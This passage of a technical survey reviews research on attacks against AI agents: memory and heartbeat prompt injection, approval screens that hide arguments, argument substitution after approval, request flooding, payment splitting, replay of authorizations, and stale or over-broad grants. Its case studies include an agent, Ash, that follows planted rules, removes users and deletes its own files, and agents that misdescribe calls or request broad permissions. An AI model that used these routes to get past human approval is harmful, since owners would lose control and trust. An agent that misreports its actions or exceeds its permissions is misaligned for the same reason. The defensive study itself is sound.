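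In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link in its memory to the document, which the researcher could still edit. He later added "holidays" with rules for how agents should behave. When he reminded Ash to check the date, it followed the new rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

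The link in memory never changed, so checking the memory file for new text would have found nothing. The attack also needed a reminder, which a person supplied by chat. An instruction in a heartbeat checklist to consult the document would have made the reminder unnecessary.

### Is the trigger or the memory to blame?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the danger to background runs that share the owner's session. Their experiments cannot show how much of the danger comes from running in the background and how much from sharing the session, because every test used a heartbeat in the main session. The researchers did not test the same posts when a user asked the agent to read them, or during a heartbeat with its own session.

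*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared runs started by a user with runs started by a heartbeat. The attacker planted a plausible work rule or recommendation in an email, chat post, forum or marketplace listing. In the email scenario, the rule was to add a hidden recipient to future messages. The agent read the planted text during a legitimate task and could save it to its files. The researchers then copied only those files into a new session and gave the agent another ordinary task.

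With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no defence, the attack succeeded in 50 of 60 trials that began with a user's request and 47 of 60 that began with a heartbeat. The heartbeat trials had more successes in one scenario, fewer in two and the same number in the fourth.

| Scenario | User-started | Heartbeat-started |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden recipient for email | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Copied chat messages | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
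| False source in a forum | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| False source in a marketplace | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

A total difference of three trials in 60 is small enough to be chance. The heartbeat runs also received a follow-up request from the test software, so they were not fully unattended. Still, the results give no sign that a model is easier to fool when a timer starts the run. The advantage of a background trigger comes from the number of runs, their timing and the chance that someone notices, all of which the trials held constant.

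Memory has a more direct effect. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues put a harmless writing habit, adding a short section on risks and assumptions, into the memory of an agent running GPT-5.5. The agent followed the habit in 14 of 30 tasks when no user had asked for it, and in none of the 30 when the user's request said otherwise. OpenClaw's files do not show whether a line came from the owner or from something the agent read, so a stranger's rule can look like the owner's.

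An attacker's text can be stored without taking effect. When Ma and colleagues kept outside claims in a separate file that the acting part of the agent could not read, the attacker's text remained stored in 119 of 120 trials with Sonnet 4.6, but none of the attacks succeeded.

### What an isolated session changes

Running each heartbeat in its own session separates it from the owner's conversation, but not from the agent's files or tools.

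| Effect of a background run | Shared session | Isolated session |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's next question reaches a model that still sees the stranger's text | Possible | Prevented |
| The agent saves the text to a memory file | Possible | Possible if the run can write there |
| The agent changes its checklist or adds a scheduled job | Possible | Possible if the run has that permission |
| The agent sends a message or deploys a build during the run | Possible | Possible if a grant allows it |
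| The run can use warnings from earlier in the conversation | Yes | No |

An isolated session should therefore prevent the direct route behind the 61% figure, in which the user's question followed the heartbeat in the same conversation. Isolation alone would not prevent the attacks that Ma and colleagues tested, because those already crossed into a new session through saved files. OpenClaw can load fewer of those files during a heartbeat, which limits the effect of old notes on the background run, but the owner's next ordinary session may still load a note that the run saved.

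Isolating runs from each other can also remove useful history. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the mismatch in the channel where it had already refused him. When he opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted him as the owner. It then deleted its memory and configuration files at his request. If every run of the release agent starts fresh, a stranger it refused at 10:00 can try again at 10:30 as a newcomer, unless the runtime records the refusal and the next run checks that record.

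## How can an approved action turn into one nobody approved?

Planted text, altered tools and unattended runs can lead an agent to propose a harmful tool call. A common safeguard is to require a person's approval before consequential calls. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval during a run.

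The pause protects the owner only if the action that runs is the one she approved. Suppose the release agent proposes to run a deployment script with two arguments, build 41 and the production server. The runtime stores the call, shows it to the owner, records her approval and carries out the call. This can go wrong in several ways:

- The approval screen leaves out part of the call, such as a second server.
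- The agent writes the description that the owner reads, and the description is false.
- Someone replaces the build number in the stored call after she has approved it.
- The call stays the same, but the script's contents change, or a folder it names now leads somewhere else.
- The approval takes the form of a token that the deployment service accepts for any build.

*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) applies its title to cases where a product uses a person's genuine decision about one action to release a materially different one. The term applies only if the attacker could not have caused the second action directly.

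### Seventeen fixed flaws in three products

Such failures have occurred in released software. In the paper on temporary authority, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, which are notices that describe software flaws. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two concern the code editor Cursor, and two concern Claude Code. Under rules set before the reading began, each advisory had to identify a version that fixes the flaw, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside that permission's scope. The rules excluded command-parsing errors, forged approvals, and effects that ran without any approval. Santos-Grueiro also left out four borderline cases.

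| What went wrong | Flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed between approval and execution | 5 | A script's contents, the target of a folder link, a plugin's configuration |
| The approver saw something other than the full command | 3 | Hidden arguments, a different program |
| A standing permission recorded too little of the action | 4 | The same program with other arguments, the same command in another folder |
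| Another part of the executed request differed | 5 | A different machine, environment settings or plugin version |

In 12 of the 17 cases, the product ran something the approval had never covered, and nothing changed after the approval. A team that looks only for changes after approval would miss those 12. Vendors classified four of the other five cases as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, but none of the 12.

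The collection contains only flaws that someone found, reported and fixed, so it doesn't show how common such flaws are. OpenClaw may have a large share because the project publishes many advisories, not because it is less secure than its competitors.

### Arguments missing from the approval screen

In one of the 17 flaws, OpenClaw sent a command to a *shell*, the program that interprets typed commands. The command consisted of a short template and the values to fill it. The approval screen showed only the template, but the values determined which program would run.

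Kumar reproduced this flaw with a harmless hidden command that created a marker file. In OpenClaw 2026.2.23, the hidden command ran after approval in all three trials. OpenClaw refused the same command when nobody had approved anything. Version 2026.2.24 checked the complete command and refused it all three times, but still ran an approved command that hadn't been changed.

An approval prompt can also leave out a detail that looks trivial. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), an entry in a public advisory database, describes how OpenClaw trimmed spaces from the parts of a command before displaying it and recording the approval, but ran the untrimmed original. Because two programs can have names that differ only by a space at the end, the approver could read the name of one program while the other ran.

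Kodathala and colleagues found a similar weakness in the forms that MCP tool servers can use to ask users questions. The server writes the text, and the software they tested passed it on unchanged. In one test, a server sent the same request for two different payments, 10 to one account and 10,000 to another, and both went through after the user's side accepted. The MCP specification already directs sensitive questions to a different mode.

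### When the agent describes its own action

Some approval requests contain only the agent's own description of what it is about to do. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a hidden copy to another address and leaves that copy out of its description.

Some products now let a model approve actions in place of a person, so the researchers gave this case to 15 language models. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description, but all refused it when they saw a card that separate software had built from the call itself and whose title named both recipients.

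Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card, but none when they read the description. In 88 of those 103 harmless-request refusals, the model objected to placeholder text that the test used in place of a real document. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

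A second test used 609 combinations of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The table gives the attack success rate for two simulated approvers, both simple programs.

| Simulated approver | Agent's description | Card with the agent's explanation | Card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the displayed action with the task | 54% | 3% | not given here |
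| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The card therefore helps only an approver who reads the call rather than the agent's explanation beside it. The 15 language models read the call, and removing the explanation hardly changed their decisions. The experiments included no people, so they don't show which of the two programs a busy owner would act like.

### Arguments replaced after approval

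Even an accurate display does not protect against this if the runtime later takes the arguments from somewhere else. Kumar tested this in Agno AgentOS, a server for running agents, with two accounts. One could start and continue a run but not approve anything, and the other belonged to an administrator who could approve.

1. The first account requested a transfer of 20 units to an approved vendor.
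2. The administrator saw exactly that transfer and approved it.
3. The first account continued the run, but sent new arguments for the same call: 2,000 units to a different destination.
4. Agno made the larger transfer, in a mock payment system.

Changing a call's arguments after approval worked in all five trials on each of seven Agno releases. Before continuing a run, Agno checked that no approval was still pending and that the call had the same identifier, but it did not compare the arguments with the approved ones. Kodathala and colleagues later found the same behaviour in version 3.1.3, then the latest.

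LangGraph's Agent Server was vulnerable under a narrower condition, a permission policy that let someone other than the approver edit the shared run. Under such a policy, Kumar replaced the pending call after the approver read it but before she decided. When the policy denied such edits, the original transfer went through unchanged.

Agent software can pause a run for approval and resume it without letting an attacker change the approved action. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, Kumar changed the arguments in the saved copy of a paused run. The toolkit compared them with its record of the approved call and refused to continue in all six trials. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether eight approval mechanisms in common agent software prevented substitution after approval. Three did, one did unless the attacker could write to the stored session, and four did not.

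### Scripts, paths and links that change before execution

An approved call can also do something new when its arguments stay the same, because some arguments only name things stored elsewhere. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes a case in OpenClaw where someone gets approval to run a script file, rewrites the file, and then lets the unchanged command run. The fix compares the script with a snapshot from the time of approval.

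Two more of the 17 flaws in OpenClaw worked in a similar way:

- The owner approved a command in a certain folder, but the folder was a *symbolic link*, an entry in the file system that points to another location. After the approval, an attacker could point the link somewhere else. OpenClaw now refuses to use a link as the working folder.
- The owner approved a program by its short name. The operating system finds such a program by searching a list of folders called PATH, so a change to the list could make the same name start a different program. OpenClaw now checks that the name still leads to the approved program.

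An updated plugin that keeps its name raises the same problem.

Fixing one case did not always fix similar ones. GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) reports that the rewritten-script attack still worked with some less common script runners until OpenClaw 2026.3.11. An earlier attempt to strengthen approvals introduced a new flaw. According to GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026), version 2026.3.1 rewrote certain commands in a way that changed their meaning, so a command that looked harmless on the approval screen could run a different local script.

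### Binding an approval to its effect

*Binding* ties an authorization to the exact action it covers. European payment rules already require it for remote payments. The code a payer enters must be valid only for the amount and payee on the screen, so changing either one invalidates the code.

Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. They list seven properties that an approval needs, and attacks that succeed when one is missing.

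| Property | Requirement | Attack that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing under the agent's control can produce or answer the approval | The agent registers its own passkey for an owner who has none |
| Effect binding | Only the exact effect that the person approved can run | Someone replaces the arguments after approval |
| Single use | An approval expires and allows at most one execution | The agent uses one approval twice |
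| Trusted display | Trusted software builds the display from the call, and different calls look different | Blank characters push the harmful part off the screen |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can check which effect the user's device signed | A web page shows one action and has the device sign another |
| Limited grants | A standing permission covers only the approved arguments, apart from stated exceptions | The agent uses permission for one payee to pay another |
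| Flood resistance | The agent cannot obtain approval by sheer number of requests | The agent sends many requests in one turn |

An approval can easily fail to be independent of the request. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from Shapira and colleagues in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, and he was not the owner.

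To enforce binding, the runtime writes the call in a fixed form, Δ, that includes every argument, and stores its hash, H(Δ), with the approval. When the agent later presents a call Δ′, the runtime runs it only if H(Δ′) = H(Δ). Changing one digit of an account number changes the hash, so the runtime refuses the call.

This comparison detects changes only to the facts that Δ contains. If Δ includes a script's name but not its contents, someone can rewrite the script without changing the hash. If Δ includes a link's name but not its target, someone can redirect the link. Deciding what belongs in Δ is therefore the difficult part, and in the OpenClaw fixes, developers added one missing fact at a time.

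The researchers' system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), runs on a separate computer, shows the card on the user's phone and has the phone sign the hash. After approval, it executes its stored copy of the call, regardless of what the agent sends later. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with other designs in 27,108 scripted trials. Replacing the arguments and redirecting a link never worked against ASU, but both worked every time when an approval covered a whole run or session instead of an exact action. A one-time code did no better, because it carries no information about the action it unlocks.

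Showing only part of the action was less effective. When the agent described its actions honestly, a card with just the payee and the amount let through 20% of the AgentDojo attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. The smaller card left out the message text and any extra recipients, where the harm in an injected email may be. These figures depend on a simulated approver whose error rates the researchers chose.

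The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same results, except in a few trials with standing permissions, which only the phone version offered. But none of the tests interfered with the computer's display, the attack a separate phone should resist.

### Approval tokens that cover too much

An approval sometimes reaches the service as a token, a piece of data the agent attaches to its request. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (Shi and Mou, 2026) examines such tokens in a simulated office system from an agent security competition. The agent had to obtain protected documents, including a confidential one about workforce planning.

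The document service first refused the agent's request, but its reply mentioned an authorization field. The agent asked a separate approval service for a token, put the token in that field, and received the document. Shi and Mou found no sign that the document service checked whether the token covered this request. They argue that a token should specify who is asking, who approved, and the resource, action, recipient and purpose. The tokens in the test named an approver and a broad type of resource, and the logs record no check that the approver had authority over the document.

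With the original instructions, the agent obtained and used a token in all nine local runs and completed the exact task in eight. In the other, it read the document but opened an access log instead of exporting the file. Twelve more runs each left out one element, such as the advice to request a token or the wording that made the task sound routine, and all 12 succeeded. Two tests with other kinds of task did not produce the same sequence.

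So the attack seems to depend more on the service than on clever wording. But the evidence comes from one small benchmark, and Shi and Mou did not test whether tokens with all six fields would have stopped the attack.

### Further effects of a truthfully named command

A command can be displayed in full and still start other programs that the display does not mention. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, call this *approval laundering*. In their example, a coding agent asked for permission to install the dependencies of Vite, a public web development project. The approval record named the command correctly, but the installation also ran a step that the project had defined, and wrote files. An attacker who can change that step, for instance by contributing to the project, can make the same command run harmful code.

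Zhang and colleagues sorted effects into six broad classes, including file changes and network access, and compared 111 approval records with what happened afterwards. In 40 cases, the record omitted at least one class of effect that occurred. Using general knowledge of the command, such as that installers write files, reduced the number to 17. Reading the project's configuration before the run reduced it to 13. All 13 were test cases that the researchers had built.

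These 40 cases can't be counted as 40 attacks, because installers normally write files and a label such as "network access" doesn't show where the data goes. The count matters because software may have to decide from the record alone. Suppose a harmless installation and a harmful one have identical records. A policy should permit the first and refuse the second, but it receives the same input both times, so it permits each with the same probability *p*. It is right about the harmless one with probability *p* and the harmful one with probability 1 − *p*, so it can't always be right about both. Only more information, or a limit on what the command can do, solves this problem.

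Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted effects from the project's files and added them to the record before approval. In 17 further workflows, this reduced missing effects from 10 to 3.

Another paper, *Approval Laundering* (2026), uses the term for a different failure, in which agent software runs a call without asking again even though the existing permission doesn't cover it. For example, a person may reasonably give an agent permission to save changes with Git without considering that Git can also run scripts stored with the project.

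### Permitted calls that add up to an unauthorized outcome

Several actions can also produce an effect that nobody authorized, even though each one passes its own check. Suppose a stranger emails the release agent to ask for the release notes of build 41 and claims that the notes should include the deployment settings. The file with those settings contains a server password. The agent then makes three calls.

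| Call | Existing permission | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the settings file | The agent may read any project file | Allowed |
| Copy its text into the release-notes folder | The agent may write to that folder | Allowed |
| Mail the new file to the stranger | The agent may send files from that folder to anyone who asks | Allowed |

The stranger now has the password. The owner gave permission to send release notes, but the runtime identifies release notes only by their folder. No grant permits disclosing a password, and none of the three checks tests for it. Requiring approval for the last call would help only if the owner opened the file, because the approval card would show the correct file name and recipient and look like an ordinary request.

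To catch this, a check has to track where the text in the file came from, which means keeping information from the first call until the third. A crude version would block all outgoing mail after the agent has read a sensitive file, which would stop the leak but also every legitimate message later in the run.

Small payments can likewise add up to an amount that would have needed approval. If the owner must approve payments above $100, an agent can pay $900 as ten payments of $90. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted trials, splitting a payment succeeded every time when the system checked each payment separately. It never succeeded when ASU also kept a running total and asked for a new approval after five effects or $200 within ten minutes. The Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for purchases by agents, supports an overall budget, but the developer has to store the running total. Otherwise,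 two payments that each fit the budget both go through, even if together they exceed it.

### What a person's approval cannot prevent

A person may approve a harmful action that the screen describes correctly, and binding then guarantees that exactly that action runs. For example, an approval card for the bounced-refund attack by Liu and colleagues would have shown only genuine details. Kumar excludes such cases from the definition of a failed approval, as do Kodathala and colleagues, so their success rates don't include them.

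An attacker who controls the agent can also have it send many approval requests, so that the owner is more likely to accept a harmful one by mistake. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on approval requests within a run in any of the seven runtimes where they could test for one. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 pending requests. If an owner accepts 5% of harmful requests, and her mistakes are independent, she has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 such requests.

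In the scripted trials, flooding an approver with requests succeeded every time when requests were unlimited. ASU allows one open request per session and blocks the agent after three refusals, but even with these limits, flooding succeeded in 45 to 60% of trials. The approver was again a program with assumed error rates.

Asking less often doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a session of ten tasks in which each request made the approver more likely to accept the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about every action and in 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, but most of those successes were actions the system no longer asked about. The ranking of the three policies changed with how quickly approvers were assumed to tire, and the researchers had no measurements of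 real people to base that assumption on.

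## How can an old authorization be used again?

An approval that covers exactly one action can still cause harm if the runtime accepts it again after its intended use (replay) or accepts it after the task or facts behind it have changed (stale reuse).

A replay can happen without a planted report. Suppose the release agent deploys build 41 at 10:30 with the owner's approval, but the deployment service's reply gets lost. At 10:50 the team rolls back to build 40. The 11:00 run finds an approved deployment with no recorded result, so it deploys build 41 again.

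Stale reuse can occur when an approved script changes. Suppose the owner chose "always allow" when the agent asked to run the deployment script. Three months later, someone changes the script so that it also copies the customer database to a test server, and the agent runs it without asking. A limit on the number of uses would not have helped, because the owner intended the grant for many uses. Comparing the script with the version she approved would have stopped the copying, but not the second deployment of build 41, because that build had not changed.

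### Reserving an approval before the effect

The usual protection against replay is a *single-use identifier*. The runtime gives each approval its own number, records the number when the approval is used, and refuses any later request that carries it.

If the runtime marks an approval as used only after the service replies, two runs that start almost together can both find it unused and both deploy. An attacker whose emails start runs could try to cause this by sending two at once. The runtime therefore has to *reserve* the approval before it sends the call, by checking that the approval is free and marking it as taken in a single indivisible step.

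*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CapLease, in which an approval starts as issued, becomes prepared just before the call, and becomes committed when the service returns a receipt. In the paper's test, eight workers competed for the same approval for each of 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, and no approval was used more often than allowed.

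### Retry or refuse after a crash

If the runtime restarts after a crash and finds an approval that is reserved but has no recorded result, it cannot tell from its own records whether the service acted before the crash. The reservation alone therefore does not determine what the runtime should do next.

| What happened before the crash | If the runtime retries | If the runtime refuses |
|---|---|---|
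| The call never reached the service | The approved deployment happens once | The approved deployment never happens |
| The service acted, but the reply was lost | The deployment happens twice | The deployment has happened once |

Retrying is right in the first case and refusing is right in the second, so neither rule is always safe. An attacker who can block replies can create the second case deliberately.

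The service can resolve this if it supports *idempotency keys*. The runtime sends such a key with the call and repeats the same key on every retry. A service that has already acted on the key returns the earlier result instead of acting again. CapLease computes the key from its record of the approval, so every retry of one approved use carries the same key. If a person approved *b* uses, the system aims to guarantee that

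effects ≤ admitted calls ≤ issued uses ≤ *b*.

Whether the first inequality holds depends on the service. Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted processes in 12,000 test schedules and found no duplicate effects when the service honoured the keys, but duplicates occurred with a service that did not.

A runtime may also abandon the first request and issue a replacement with a new key. This is dangerous if the first request was only delayed, because both may arrive. Tong and colleagues designed AID-Guard to prevent this. A missing reply does not prove that the first request had no effect, so AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved and issues no replacement while the outcome is unknown. It releases the approval, or transfers it to a single replacement, only once there is proof that the first request had no effect and that the service will reject it if it arrives later.

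The researchers tested this in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and accepted one replacement. In another 30, a confirmation and a cancellation overlapped. Stripe cancelled the payment every time, so these trials did not test what happens when the confirmation succeeds instead. In ten more, AID-Guard crashed after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before recording the cancellation. After restarting, it blocked a replacement until it had checked with Stripe. None of these trials produced a duplicate payment.

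Many services cannot guarantee that they will reject a delayed request. For these services, AID-Guard does not retry or replace a call whose outcome is unknown. This avoids duplicates but may lose a legitimate action, so someone has to check whether the call took effect. The release agent's owner can easily see which build is running, but she may have to ask the recipient whether an email arrived.

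### A new token for an old decision

A single-use token doesn't prevent a repeated action if the system issues a new token for the same decision. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user confirms a $500 transfer once. The agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, receives a second token, and transfers another $500, even though each token is used only once. Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay*.

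Such repetition is likely because language models tend to plan again when a result is unclear. The experiment covered three model families, the 282 actions and four kinds of uncertain outcome, with three runs of each combination. The agent proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 of the 10,152 runs (39.8%).

| Uncertain outcome | Runs with an equivalent second call |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
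| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

These figures show that replay can happen without an attacker, but not how often agents repeat calls in ordinary use, because every run included an uncertain outcome. A comparison system that tracked only token numbers rejected every old token but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated calls.

CapLease counts uses of the user's decision instead. Its record identifies the user, the operation, all the arguments, the target and the particular confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record, with no additional uses. A user who wants to send another $500 has to confirm again, which creates a new record.

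Another version kept the whole record on a server and gave the agent only a reference to it. It protected equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the token's format. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, three published defences that check whether an action is allowed, let through every repeated call in the 282 test workflows because the repeated action was allowed and none of them counts how many times an authorization is used.

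Counting also requires the system to recognize when two differently written calls request the same action. In a test with 324 equivalent pairs, the system initially missed 13.9%. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%, and the system did not mistake any of 324 pairs of different actions for duplicates.

### Replay between agents

Replay can also occur when agents delegate. Suppose the release agent passes an approved deployment to a second agent, which passes it to a third. Each message gets a new identifier. If the third agent checks only message identifiers, the second can send it the same approval in two messages, and the third won't detect the reuse.

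*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a prototype that uses one single-use identifier for each request and another for the authorization it carries. In the paper's simulated insurance claim, a patient's agent creates the authorization, a hospital's agent checks and forwards the claim, and an insurer's agent decides on it. The prototype rejected all 100 repeated requests and all 100 reused authorizations.

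The agents kept their lists of used identifiers in memory, so a restart would erase them. An unexpired authorization could then presumably work a second time. Donno and colleagues did not test restarts, simultaneous duplicates or several copies of the same verifier, the conditions that make replay hard to prevent in practice.

The prototype also assumed that the agents in the chain were honest, because they shared the secret key that protected the authorization. In a separate test, the hospital's agent used this key to raise the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, and the claim passed every check. An agent with the key could probably also write a new identifier into an old authorization, so that checking the list of used identifiers would not detect the reuse.

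### What coding agents record when a user approves

Many coding agents let a user approve future actions of the same kind, so the agent doesn't have to ask again. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what eight of these agents store when a user gives such an approval. They traced each agent's code from the approval to the later check, then changed one detail of an action at a time to see whether the agent asked again.

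| Agent | What it stores | How broadly it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name | Approving one shell command allows all of them |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | Approving a permission change to one file allows changes to others |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | Any command that begins the same way matches |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The grant belongs to one project |
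| Cline | A setting for a type of capability | It covers that capability |
| Continue | A policy for a tool | It covers that tool |
| OpenHands | A permission for the session | It lasts for one conversation |
| Aider | A refusal | It applies to a particular prompt |

None of the four stored rules at the top of the table includes the reason for the approval. Codex, for instance, saves its rule in a folder that all projects share, without recording the task or project that led to it. In a local test, a rule from one project let a matching command run in another without a new approval prompt. The rule also let the command write a test file outside the project, which Codex's sandbox had previously blocked. The researchers tested these steps separately and did not carry out a complete attack through Codex's interface.

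Zhang and colleagues call permission that outlives its context *residual authority*. They measured how fast it builds up over ordinary tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Of the later actions that would have needed approval at first, they counted how many no longer did. With Goose, none needed approval after one earlier task. With Gemini CLI, 12% no longer needed it after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. After 64 tasks, the share was only 12% with Codex and 11% with OpenCode.

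### How old grants increase attack success

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these grants help a prompt injection succeed, using 508 attack cases from AgentDojo and six models. Before each attack, the agent received the permissions that up to 64 harmless tasks would have left behind. They chose these tasks without checking whether the resulting permissions would help the attacker. Each grant let the agent call a tool with any arguments, as in Goose.

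An attack had to pass through three stages. The model had to attempt the harmful action, an old grant had to admit it without a new question, and the action had to achieve the attacker's goal. The success rate is the product of the three:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(admitted | attempt) × P(goal achieved | admitted).

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor covers only cases where the model made an attempt. For GPT-4.1 after 64 harmless tasks, the calculation is 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279. Out of 1,000 such cases, the model would attempt the action in 408, old grants would admit it in about 406, and the attacker would succeed in about 279.

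| Earlier tasks (GPT-4.1) | Attempted | Admitted, if attempted | Successful, if admitted | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.173 | 0.780 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.399 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.175 |
| 64 | 0.408 | 0.995 | 0.687 | 0.279 |

The share of attempts hardly changes, because the model has no information about which grants the runtime has stored. Nearly all the increase comes from the runtime allowing more and more of the same attempts.

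Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in only one case at each history length, or about 0.2% of cases. After 64 tasks, the old grants allowed that attempt, but it did not achieve the attacker's goal, so the overall success rate was zero. Even if it had, the overall rate could not have exceeded about 0.2%, because an attack can succeed only if the model attempts the action. Llama 3.3 70B attempted the action in 2.6% of cases and had an overall success rate of 0.4%.

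The study used one fixed attack template, so an adaptive attack might raise these low rates. Grants already in place would allow the extra attempts.

The baseline is zero because, without old grants, the test blocked every action that had side effects and was not needed for the current task, as if the user refused every extra request. Real users approve some harmful requests, so old grants would add less to their risk than these figures suggest.

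### Narrower grants

The breadth of a grant made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test after 64 harmless tasks, this time with narrower rules. Under the middle rule, approval to email one address also covered other addresses at the same domain. The narrowest rule limited approval to the same operation on the same resource, such as another email to the same address.

| Attack success after 64 tasks | Any use of the tool | Same general scope | Exact resource |
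|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some attacks still succeeded with exact matching because a later task can use the same resource for a different purpose. If the release agent's owner once let it email a supplier about an invoice, a rule that stores only "send mail" and the supplier's address also allows it to email that supplier the company's passwords. When no permission carried over from earlier tasks, the attack success rate fell to zero for every model.

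### The same command in a changed environment

Exact matching also misses changes to the files a command depends on, as in the OpenClaw flaws involving rewritten scripts. Zhang and colleagues tested the real approval systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose against such changes, using 55 cases based on Terminal-Bench.

| What changed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The program that a command name starts | 21 |
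| A library that a script loads | 20 |
| The project's configuration | 10 |
| The contents of a script | 2 |
| The project or folder that a command refers to | 2 |

In one case, Goose had to run a benchmark script. During an ordinary first run, the test software chose "always allow", and Goose stored permission for its shell tool. The researchers then added a line to the script to create a harmless marker file. With no stored permission, Goose asked before running the changed script, the test software refused, and no marker appeared. With the stored permission, Goose ran the changed script without asking, and the marker appeared. The result was the same in all five repetitions.

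Old grants raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three agents. Goose, which has the broadest rules, was affected in four of the five groups, Gemini CLI in three, and Codex only slightly. The largest increases came from changed script contents, which raised attack success by 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose. That group had only two cases, so the exact sizes mean little.

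A model that refuses nearly every injected instruction could still be vulnerable to these attacks, because the agent runs the command its task requires and the harm comes from a file. Asking the user for approval again may not have protected them. The test assumed the user would refuse, but many people would probably approve again if the approval prompt showed only the same familiar command. To make a better decision, they would also need to see that the script had changed.

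### Repository content that elicits broad permissions

In those tests, the user gave permission during honest work. An attacker can also try to influence which permission the agent requests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Approval to Abuse*, using Codex CLI and Claude Code, each running two models. They prepared repositories in which a routine task seemed to need repeated use of a powerful command. The agent then asked the user to approve a lasting rule that covered much more than the task.

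Each of the four combinations had 25 cases, with attacker goals such as reading private files, sending data out or deleting files. A language model judged that the agent had requested a rule broad enough for the attacker's goal in 58 of the 100 cases. Planted text that openly asked for the rule worked in 32 cases. The agents requested no such rule when the repositories were unmodified.

The researchers then assumed that the user approved, changed the repository again, and let the agent continue.

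| Agent and model | Broad rule requested (of 25) | Attacker's goal then achieved | Achieved with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 17 | 13 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The attacker achieved its goal without another question in 47 of the 58 cases (81%). In 33 of those 47, a successful harmful action matched the newly approved rule. In the other 14, the agent used a permission it already had, so those cases are weaker evidence that the new rule caused the harm. Sonnet 5 often found another way to finish the task and avoided the harmful step.

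The attacker could rehearse on a copy of the agent with the same model and settings. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many users would accept such a rule. Lasting rules are common, though. Yang and colleagues cite a June 2026 Anthropic figure that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had manually set up at least one rule for shell commands. The figure doesn't show how broad those rules are.

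This attack uses a safeguard against too many questions to gain permission. Binding would not stop it, because the screen shows the broad rule correctly.

### Which reported cases involved a steered agent?

Zhang and colleagues cite advisories for Codex and Gemini CLI as examples of authority that outlasted its context, but the advisories describe missing or ignored checks, not the reuse of an old approval.

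The Codex flaw affected version 0.23.0 and earlier. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), Codex loaded settings from a project's folder without asking, and those settings could contain commands that ran immediately. An attacker therefore didn't need to steer the model. The flaw was triggered when a user started Codex inside a malicious or compromised repository, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail*.

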